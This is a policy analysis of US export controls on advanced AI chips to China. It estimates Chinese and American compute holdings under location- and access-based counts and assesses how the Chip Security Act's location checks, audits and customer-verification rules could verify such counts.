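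Running finished models is far easier to split across data centers than training, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, far more than enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and a data center can provide four such racks without a licence. BIS wanted to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is a much better barrier to training than to running them.

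A threshold for each customer's worldwide total would close this gap, but a provider could not apply it alone. The provider in Frankfurt knows its own contracts but cannot check what the same laboratory rents in Osaka. BIS would have to collect records of every rental to a Chinese company, including small ones, and add them up itself, which would amount to a full Access count. Under the present rule, the small rentals need no licence application, so BIS may never learn of them.

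### A licence requirement for five countries

The same document also sets a requirement based on location: exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the customer or the number of chips. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports must be filed monthly.

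The two requirements overlap only in part. The table assumes that each data center is new and has no other Chinese tenants.

| Chips | Licence because of remote users? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s for a Malaysian bank's own use in Kuala Lumpur | No | Yes |
| 700 H100s in Frankfurt, all rented to a Beijing laboratory | No | No |
| 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt, all rented to a Beijing laboratory | Yes | No |
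| 2,000 H100s that a US cloud company runs in Johor for American customers | No | No, if it reports |
| The same 2,000 in Johor, rented to a Beijing laboratory | Yes | No, if it reports |
| 2,000 H100s in Virginia, rented to a Beijing laboratory | No | No |

The bank needs a licence for 100 chips that no Chinese company will use, while a German provider can give a Beijing laboratory remote access to 700 without one. This makes sense if the country requirement is meant to prevent smuggling, but less sense if it is meant to limit Chinese computing power. The exporter can't be certain that the bank is a real customer or that the chips will stay in Kuala Lumpur, and a licence application gives officials the chance to check.

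The country requirement has no numerical limits, unlike the Diffusion Framework, which the same rule formally rescinds. Malaysia, for example, has no allocation that a Chinese tenant could use up. But BIS should be able to use licences and the reports on American companies' chips to track how many chips enter each of the five countries, which would help with a Location count there. Neither source would cover the chips that arrived before November 2026.

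The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also put pressure on host governments. It says that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible responses include import restrictions, further licence requirements and blacklisting the companies involved. Restrictions on exports to the United States could cost Malaysia or Thailand far more than losing some data center business, so a host government has a reason to police Chinese tenants even where its own law permits them.

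### Early effects

The clearest case so far is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the company's search for chips in Europe. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.) In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

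That deal was probably far above the threshold. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting 300 chips for a year costs about $7.9 million, so $150 million would pay for 19 years. Renting in Europe would not avoid the licence requirement for a cluster of that size, although Moonshot could still rent smaller clusters from several European companies.

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot now expects the usual six-month interval between its major models to double. The company is unusually exposed to the new restrictions because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Its rival Z.AI had planned a November release for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of Reuters' sources said the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions can't explain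 the whole delay, since Z.AI had still not finished training the model in November. Faisal also attributes the delays partly to a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Suppliers and lenders have reacted more broadly than the threshold requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order. Some operators that had signed up Chinese companies are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

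The country requirement probably caused more of the halt in shipments than the remote-access threshold did. A supplier worried only about Chinese tenants would still ship to a Malaysian bank, but under the country requirement that shipment needs a licence too. Suppliers may also be cautious because of the Megaspeed investigation and the congressional scrutiny of Nvidia, so the $12.58 billion can't be attributed to the rule alone. Part of that amount may return once BIS starts granting licences.

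The rule affects the two counts differently. When Moonshot gives up a cluster in Indonesia, the Access count for Chinese companies is lower than it would have been, but the chips can still add to Indonesia's Location count if another customer takes them. Halted shipments slow the growth of the four countries' Location counts and leave China's unchanged. Chips are a smuggling risk if their operators can't find new tenants. If some of those chips ended up in Shanghai, the rule would have increased the number installed in China.

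Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a SemiAnalysis forecast. This would suit a rule that sets a threshold for each data center, since a company can split the running of models among many small sites much more easily than the training. It would also make Chinese laboratories more dependent on chips inside China for training, the work that most needs large clusters.

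Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, in Stan's report, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual authorship doesn't make the rule invalid, but BIS staff will have to interpret a text that other agencies wrote when they decide which data centers are linked, which clusters are recommenders and which applications to approve.

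## How much AI hardware China holds under each count

At the end of 2025, China had roughly 2.0 million H100-equivalents on its territory, and Chinese companies owned or rented about 1.0 million more abroad. The United States had about 14.4 million. China's total was therefore about 14 percent of the US total on a Location count and 21 percent on an Access count, both far above the SCALE Act's 5 percent ceiling. The estimates for smuggling and remote access could each be wrong by a factor of two, but China exceeds the ceiling under almost any combination of them.

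Most of the Chinese figures below come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), which tried to count every chip according to how China got it. The figure for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on more individual cases. Each range in the Chinese rows has an estimated 90 percent chance of containing the true number.

| Part | H100-equivalents, around the end of 2025 | Range | Main method |
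|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Sales data and company reports |
| Legally imported chips | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 | Indictments and press investigations |
| Chips owned abroad and chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 together | 600,000–1,800,000 | Reports and tender documents on known clusters |
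| All chips in the United States | 14,400,000 | 13,600,000–15,000,000 | Customs records and sales data |
| All chips US companies own worldwide | 16,000,000 | at least 14,900,000 | Sales data and company filings |

Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba also count under the bill, but their holdings are probably small. All the totals are cumulative, and ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out.

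### Chips inside China

Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, from roughly 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Nine smaller designers supply the rest, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 70,500. "Chinese-made" is a loose label, because TSMC in Taiwan made the cores of many Huawei chips. ChinaTalk took the Huawei numbers from Epoch AI's sales database, which relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Much of the uncertainty is about how fast Huawei's chips are compared with an H100, rather than how many there are.

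Wafer capacity is a poor guide to China's stock of AI chips. SemiAnalysis put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year, far more than Huawei has sold. One reason for the gap is limited memory supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

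ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. About 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100-equivalents, make up nearly half of the total. Most of the rest are A100s, A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold before BIS tightened the rules in October 2022 and October 2023. The A800 and H800 had slower links between chips than the A100 and H100. The count stops before the H200 deliveries of 2026.

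Smuggling is much harder to estimate, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. It first looked at diversion, meaning chips that leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations alleged that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, had gone missing or been redirected. Two cases account for most of this total. Employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted chips equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

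Epoch AI then adjusted the total downward for false or overstated allegations and upward for undetected cases. The upward adjustment matters most, and it depends on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. If they detect 10 percent, 100,000 known chips imply a million smuggled chips in total. If they detect 25 percent, the total is 400,000, and if they detect 80 percent, it is 125,000. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible and took 25 percent as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

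Epoch AI's second method looked at resale within China, where selling restricted chips is legal and journalists can talk to the vendors. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000). The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. Averaging thousands of random draws from the two gave a combined median of 660,000, which isn't halfway between the other two because both distributions have long upper tails.

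The two methods agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent. Both use some of the same press reports, and neither can detect a scheme that a Chinese company ran for itself without leaving a trace. ChinaTalk's figure was lower, at 452,000. The two groups disagree more about the type of chips than the number, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

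### Checks on the total

The first three rows of the table add up to 2,027,000 H100-equivalents in China. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips. China's share is therefore about 14 percent of the US share, which matches the ratio from the table's individual parts. Customs records can be used this way because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most chips pass through Taiwan's customs.

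But the agreement is less reassuring because the customs data run into 2026. If the world's stock grew from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by mid-2026, 10 percent would be 3.2 million. China would have had to add 1.2 million in six months, far more than Huawei's output and legal H200 sales can explain. Either the total for the end of 2025 is too low, or smugglers brought in many more chips in 2026.

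Nanos and colleagues suggest there was more smuggling. In December 2026 they wrote that their data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were Blackwells in racks of 72. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median, though they cover most of another year.

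China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz). At the price Indosat paid for its racks, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 74,000 Blackwell chips, or 186,000 H100-equivalents. That amount is plausible for a single route and fits within Epoch AI's estimate of the national total.

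A Chinese government speech, which a reader cited under ChinaTalk's article, put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, the usual unit in Chinese statistics, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. Chinese officials may not know about all the smuggled chips or may not want to include them. Without smuggled chips, the table's total is 1.37 million.

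Analysts can use satellite images to measure individual sites but not yet the whole country. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware. Adding up known sites would give too low a total, because many sites are not publicly known. For that reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) warned that its figures for Chinese clusters, which come from Epoch AI's data, are lower bounds.

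### Chips owned or rented abroad

ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access is about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, a figure it calls "the mother of all uncertainties". It listed known clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, gave each a range of possible sizes, and applied a multiplier to account for clusters nobody has reported. It then drew randomly from these ranges to produce the estimate. The range is narrow for INF Tech's cluster, whose chip count is known, and wide for a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle, which is the largest source of uncertainty.

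ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The US government also lacked complete information. In August 2026, BIS was still working out how Chinese companies legally rent chips overseas (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

A May 2026 analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that large US-headquartered cloud providers own and allows for what American laboratories rent. The upper figure is the most Chinese companies could be renting, and there is no sign that they rent close to that much. Google, Microsoft and other providers use much of their hardware for their own products.

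No public estimate separates the chips that Chinese companies own abroad from those they rent, and ChinaTalk combines them in one figure of 1,026,000. Chinese companies probably own some of them, because their foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy Blackwells for months before BIS closed that route in 2026, as Feith told the Senate. The split doesn't affect the Access count, but a count by location and ownership could be anywhere from 2,027,000, if Chinese companies rent everything they use abroad, to 3,053,000, if they own it all.

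### The American totals

ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and a 72 percent share would put 14.4 million of them in the United States. The exact share at the end of 2025 is uncertain. 何 reports that the United States took 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, so its share of everything acquired by the end of 2025 may have been closer to 68 percent, or 13.6 million. But Epoch AI had earlier put the American share at about 75 percent, or 15 million. The 5 percent ceiling is therefore about 720,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 680,000 to 750,000.

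American companies own somewhat more than this worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 14.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding xAI, which had roughly 660,000, brings the total to 14.9 million. The estimate of 16 million for large US cloud providers is better because it covers more companies, though it still leaves some out.

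The bill doesn't use that ownership total. Using it as the comparison would lower China's share from 14 to 13 percent by location and from 21 to 19 percent by access, so it would hardly help an exporter. Excluding American chips that serve customers abroad, as the bill arguably does, would have a larger effect. If those chips were a fifth of the 14.4 million, the ceiling would fall to 576,000.

### Whether China is over the ceiling

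The next table divides each Chinese total by 14.4 million. The low column uses the bottom of the range for every Chinese part and the high column uses the top, so the range between them is wider than a true 90 percent range.

| Count | Chinese total | Share of the US total | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 2,027,000 | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| Location plus ownership abroad | 2,027,000 to 3,053,000 | 14% to 21% | 9% | 35% |
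| Access | 3,053,000 | 21% | 13% | 35% |

China would be above 5 percent under every count, even in the low column. The Access count here assumes that Chinese companies can use nearly all the chips in China and includes chips abroad only if Chinese companies own or rent them. If it also included chips they could rent but haven't, the 9 million upper limit on cloud rentals would replace the 1,026,000, and the share would be about 77 percent.

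These totals include some chips that the bill would not count. Leaving out the H20s removes 224,000 H100-equivalents and brings China's share to 12.5 percent by location and about 20 percent by access. Some chips from the smaller Chinese designers may not count either. T-Head's chips average 0.15 H100-equivalents, or about 2,375 TPP. That is just under one of the thresholds, so whether they count depends on their silicon area.

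Without smuggled chips, rented chips and H20s, China's total would be 1,143,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.9 percent of the US total, which is still above the ceiling. If Chinese production and legal imports were also at the bottom of their ranges, China's total would fall to about 731,000. That is 5.1 percent of a US total of 14.4 million, or 4.9 percent of 15 million. So China could have been under the ceiling only if both low values were right, the US total was near the top of its range, and almost nobody had smuggled any chips. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers brought in more than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

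The answer is also the same if we count only the chips that Chinese companies have openly bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. That is about 7 percent of the American total, while ChinaTalk's figures for domestic chips and legal imports imply 9.5 percent. Epoch AI's figure is lower mainly because it covers Huawei's chips but not those of other Chinese designers.

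The smuggling and rental estimates matter much more for how far China is over the ceiling. Across Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone, the Location count's share varies from about 11.5 to 20.6 percent. Across the range for remote access, the Access count's share varies from about 18 to 27 percent. Both estimates may include Megaspeed's missing chips, but these amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8 percent of the US total, so counting all of them twice would not change the result much.

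The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks the Access total by estimating how much hardware China's AI industry would need to train its models and serve its users. The result was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The first part had reached 2.8 million with its lower smuggling figure, and the two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished. The match only mildly supports the Access total, because the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and says that both totals could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

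### How the metric changes the share

H100-equivalents measure 8-bit operations, but the SCALE Act requires a separate comparison for each metric. Memory bandwidth changes the comparison most because the H20 has about 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for an H100. China's 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to 224,000 H100s in operations but 1,785,000 in memory bandwidth. If every other chip in both countries had as much bandwidth per operation as an H100, China's share by location would rise from 14 percent measured by operations to 25 percent measured by bandwidth.

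The bill's definition leaves out the H20, the chip that contributes most to China's capacity for running models, so the bill's bandwidth comparison would miss this increase.

China's share is probably slightly smaller when measured by TPP than in H100-equivalents, because TPP counts the higher 4-bit speed of Nvidia's newest chips. A GB300 equals 2.5 H100s at 8 bits but 3.8 by TPP. If such chips made up a third of the American total in H100-equivalents, switching to TPP would raise that total from 14.4 million to 16.8 million H100s and lower China's share by location to about 12 percent.

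Measuring by power instead raises China's share, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centers puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, so Horinger's 286 megawatts would be 30 percent of that. Horinger therefore seems to need about four times as much power for each unit of computing, although 286 megawatts is an upper figure and Colossus 2 has newer chips than most American data centers. If Chinese-made chips in general needed twice as much power as American ones, China's share by location would be about 20 percent measured in power. If they needed four times as much, it would be 33 percent.

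China also looks stronger when measured by its number of chips than by their computing power. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their computing power, because it depends more on weaker chips.

China would probably appear to be falling behind faster on a metric for running AI agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in computing power with growth in a new index, which also measures memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. World capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. The index evidently favors the newest chips, few of which China gets legally.

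### What changes the totals fastest

New American data centers change the percentage more than anything else. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports Epoch AI's estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table starts from the totals for the end of 2025 and shows the separate effect of each of several changes.

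| Change | H100-equivalents | Location share | Access share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock grows 2.6-fold in a year | US total up 23 million | 14% to 5.4% | 21% to 8.2% |
| Huawei's output for 2026 | China up 155,000–400,000 | up 1–3 points | up 1–3 points |
| All the licensed H200s reach China | China up 880,000 | up 6 points | up 6 points |
| Foreign providers lose $12.58 billion of Chinese rentals | Chinese access down about 400,000 | no change | down 3 points |

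If China had acquired nothing after 2025 and American growth had continued at this pace, China would have fallen under the ceiling in early 2027 counted by location and around the middle of that year counted by access. But China did acquire more. Over the same year, it would have had to keep its additions below about 5 percent of American additions, and customs data suggest that its share has been much larger.

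The Huawei row uses the Institute for Progress's forecast, which Feith cited, converted at 2.5 H100s per B300-equivalent. The institute's March 2026 assessment of the H200 rule, IFP (2026), implies a similar level. It estimates that BIS could allow up to a million exports, about four times the computing power China would make in the year, which puts Chinese output at around 250,000. Even the highest forecast would add little compared with American growth, but it would use up more than half of a 720,000 ceiling in one year.

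H200 sales could add more in a single year than Huawei does. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the 879,868 chips that BIS has approved would alone exceed the ceiling for the end of 2025. Far fewer seem to have arrived. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland.

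If the stockpile holds 600,000 H200s, they would add about 4 percentage points to the Location count once someone installed them on the mainland or in Hong Kong, which the bill treats as part of China. Beijing could therefore raise that count by approving a delivery. The figure may be too high, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of such sales in the quarter to October.

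The rental row is the least certain. It starts from the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that AIAIAI.FYI cites as delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The table assumes that all of it would have come from Chinese customers renting Blackwells for three years at $3 an hour, which gives about 160,000 chips. One-year contracts would give about 480,000 chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the hardware Chinese companies use abroad. Part of the business had not started, so losing it prevents a future increase instead of reducing the current total.

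Existing rentals could fall quickly, because providers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they ended half of the remote access that ChinaTalk estimated, the Access count would drop by about 513,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 percentage points, even though no chips had moved. Based on end-2025 totals, the Access count would still be nearly 18 percent.

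## The Chip Security Act and the problem of verifying a count

Analysts have to estimate China's hardware from indictments, customs data and press reports because nobody keeps a register of AI chips. For a Location count, a government would need a list of each chip's serial number and the country it is in. Chip designers and server makers know what they sold and to whom, customs agencies know what importers declared, and data center operators know what is in their racks. A chip can also provide evidence if it is online.

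For an Access count, the government would need to know which companies can use each chip, on which dates, and where those companies' ultimate parents are headquartered. Operators and their tenants have most of this information but little reason to volunteer it.

The Chip Security Act deals mainly with location. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, described the idea to Reuters in 2025. He wanted chips to show whether they were where their export licences allowed, and unlicensed chips to be prevented from starting. Later versions dropped the startup restriction.

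In June 2026, Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the House Rules Committee published. It would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the Secretary of Commerce names. It could be any of the following:

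- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic statements from a US company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks that use the reply time to a trusted server
- another method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Johor might only have to sign a statement, while a Malaysian company nearby might have to run location checks. The amendment covers roughly the same export categories as the SCALE Act but leaves out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which the SCALE Act counts. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not help verify the American side of the 5 percent comparison.

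### How a location check works

A landmark server, whose position is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

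The formula divides by 2 because the signal has to travel both ways. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor:

300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 km

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is probably within 200 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 38 through fibre, so the chip can't be there. Any reply within 13 milliseconds also rules out Hainan, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and is the nearest part of China likely to have a large data centre.

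A slow reply proves much less. The network may be congested, the signal may have taken an indirect route, or the chip may have been slow to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. A chip that really is in Johor can therefore fail the check, but a chip in Shanghai can't pass it by manipulating the delay, because its owner can only increase it.

Putting a relay computer in Johor doesn't help the owner either, because the random number still has to travel to the chip in Shanghai and back. The owner could fool the server only by extracting the chip's secret key and copying it to a machine in Johor, so the check depends on the key staying secret.

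Network researchers tested the method on ordinary internet hosts in the 2000s, with a typical error of roughly 25 kilometres in Western Europe and 100 kilometres in the United States. They used many landmark servers, and the hosts were not trying to deceive them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Foster's proposal only needs to identify the country a chip is in.

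Even that is difficult near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so the server would have to be in or near Hanoi and get its reply in less than a millisecond. A 2-millisecond reply to the server in Singapore also doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Johor or the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. That doesn't matter for detecting diversion to China, but it would matter for country limits like those in the Diffusion Framework. Enforcing those limits would require more landmark servers or a site visit.

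### Audits and chips that don't answer

An auditor can find out that some chips are missing without checking every one. Suppose a data center should have 10,000 chips and 500 of them are gone. If the auditor picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so the auditor would discover the problem about 95 percent of the time. Estimating how many chips are missing takes a much larger sample.

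Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an operator with a few weeks' warning could borrow servers from another site or fit false serial numbers. Commerce could require surprise visits in its regulations, since nothing in the amendment prevents them.

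Audits and location checks work best together. Suppose exporters have registered 100,000 chips abroad and 97,000 of them reply quickly enough to rule out China. Then at most 3,000 of the registered chips are in China, provided nobody has copied a key. Some of the 3,000 will be broken or in storage, and some will be in secure facilities with no internet connection. Auditors can concentrate on those 3,000 instead of visiting every data center. Commerce could also require companies to report chips whose location they still can't confirm after a reasonable time for repairs.

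A smuggler's easiest response is to keep the chip offline, since a cluster can train a model without contacting a server in Singapore. The check would then show that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. Whether the check deters smugglers depends on what Commerce does about chips that stop responding. It could refuse further shipments to a buyer who couldn't explain the lack of response.

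The requirement would also miss most of the chips already in China. It applies when a company exports or transfers a chip after the rules take effect, so it would never cover a chip that smugglers took to Shanghai in 2024. Nvidia could probably add the check to many older chips through a software update, but an owner trying to hide a chip wouldn't install it.

Chinese-made chips are a larger gap, at about 45 percent of the estimated hardware in China. Commerce would still have to estimate the number of Chinese-made chips from sales figures and factory output, because Huawei will not register its chips with the US government. The Act could therefore improve a Location count mainly by limiting uncertainty about future smuggling.

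### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

A cloud provider knows the size and length of each rental, who signed the contract and who pays. It also sees the network addresses people log in from, but these are weak evidence of who the customer is, because a Beijing laboratory can route its connections through an office in Singapore.

Know-your-customer checks, which banks have long had to make, would add more information. The provider would verify the customer's registration, find its owners and compare the source of payment with the name on the contract. These checks should be enough to identify ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, whose parent is well known. They work less well when the user isn't the provider's customer.

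Suppose a provider in Johor leases 4,000 chips to a Singapore reseller. The reseller rents 2,500 to local companies and 1,500 to a Dubai software firm that a Beijing laboratory secretly controls. The provider's records list the Singapore reseller as the only customer and show no Chinese use.

The reseller has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its customer list private, because the provider could otherwise sell to those customers directly. The Dubai firm has a stronger reason for secrecy, because it could lose the lease if it revealed its owner. Parent companies also use foreign subsidiaries for tax reasons, to get local licences or to reduce political risk, so a subsidiary isn't evidence of deception by itself. But each additional company makes the final user harder to find, as investigators learned with Megaspeed.

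Resellers could report their customers to the government instead of to the provider. That would protect their business from the provider and let officials combine the records. Officials would still need a way to find out who controlled the Dubai firm.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US providers of rented computing infrastructure, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. These companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses, and identify its beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

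The proposal would have helped with an Access count at Amazon or Microsoft, but not at Aolani, which isn't American. It was meant to find hackers and risky training runs, so it didn't require regular reports of how many chips each customer used. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware would probably have counted as a US customer and been exempt from most of the checks.

Public comments closed in April 2024, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. The proposal relied on executive orders that Donald Trump signed in January 2021 and Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. Commerce could still finish the identification requirement under the 2021 order.

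BIS's November 2026 rule instead requires data centers to investigate their customers, but it doesn't require all of them to submit their customer lists.

Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act could provide part of what is missing by letting Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and "current end-user". It would also let Commerce require companies that design, sell or distribute the chips to supply the information. If the end user of a rented chip is the tenant, the record could support an Access count as well as a Location count. If the end user is the data center operator, the record would list the chips ByteDance rents in Malaysia under Aolani.

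The Act doesn't define "end-user", and it allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep the record. Commerce's initial assessment would cover mechanisms for detecting whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion. Lawful rentals would not count as illegal diversion or illegal access.

### Which count is easier to verify

| | Location count | Access count |
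|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per chip for software checks, higher for site visits | Staff must investigate each customer and follow changes in ownership |
| Privacy | Shows roughly where the hardware is | Shows who rents how much, and from whom |
| Typical error | Treating broken or offline chips as smuggled | Missing tenants behind resellers, or counting shared chips twice |
| Easiest deception | Keep the chip offline and invent a reason | Sign the lease through an apparently unconnected company |

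The Location count is easier to verify, mainly because officials can see that a chip has stopped replying if a smuggler takes it offline. When a Beijing laboratory rents through the Dubai firm, however, the records are complete and look ordinary, so officials have no reason to look further. Setting up such a company is also much cheaper than extracting a secret key from a modern chip.

The location check in the earlier example sets a maximum of 3,000 diverted chips, but customer records set a minimum for Chinese use because they include only the tenants that providers have identified. If providers identified 2,000 chips rented to Chinese users and couldn't trace the users of another 1,500, the true number could be anywhere from 2,000 to 3,500.

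An Access count also goes out of date faster. Data center chips rarely move, but a lease can start or end on any day, and a customer can change owners without changing its name. A yearly audit might be enough to count the chips at a stable data center in Norway, but a useful record of its tenants would probably need monthly reports.

Counting chips by who can use them raises more serious privacy problems than counting them by location. Knowing that 10,000 chips are in Johor reveals little more than the site's power bill would. A list of every tenant would show a start-up's rivals how much computing power it had, and perhaps when it was about to train a new model. A government could keep the list confidential and publish only totals, but companies outside the United States would have to trust an American agency with it.

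### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him otherwise in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He says their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing.

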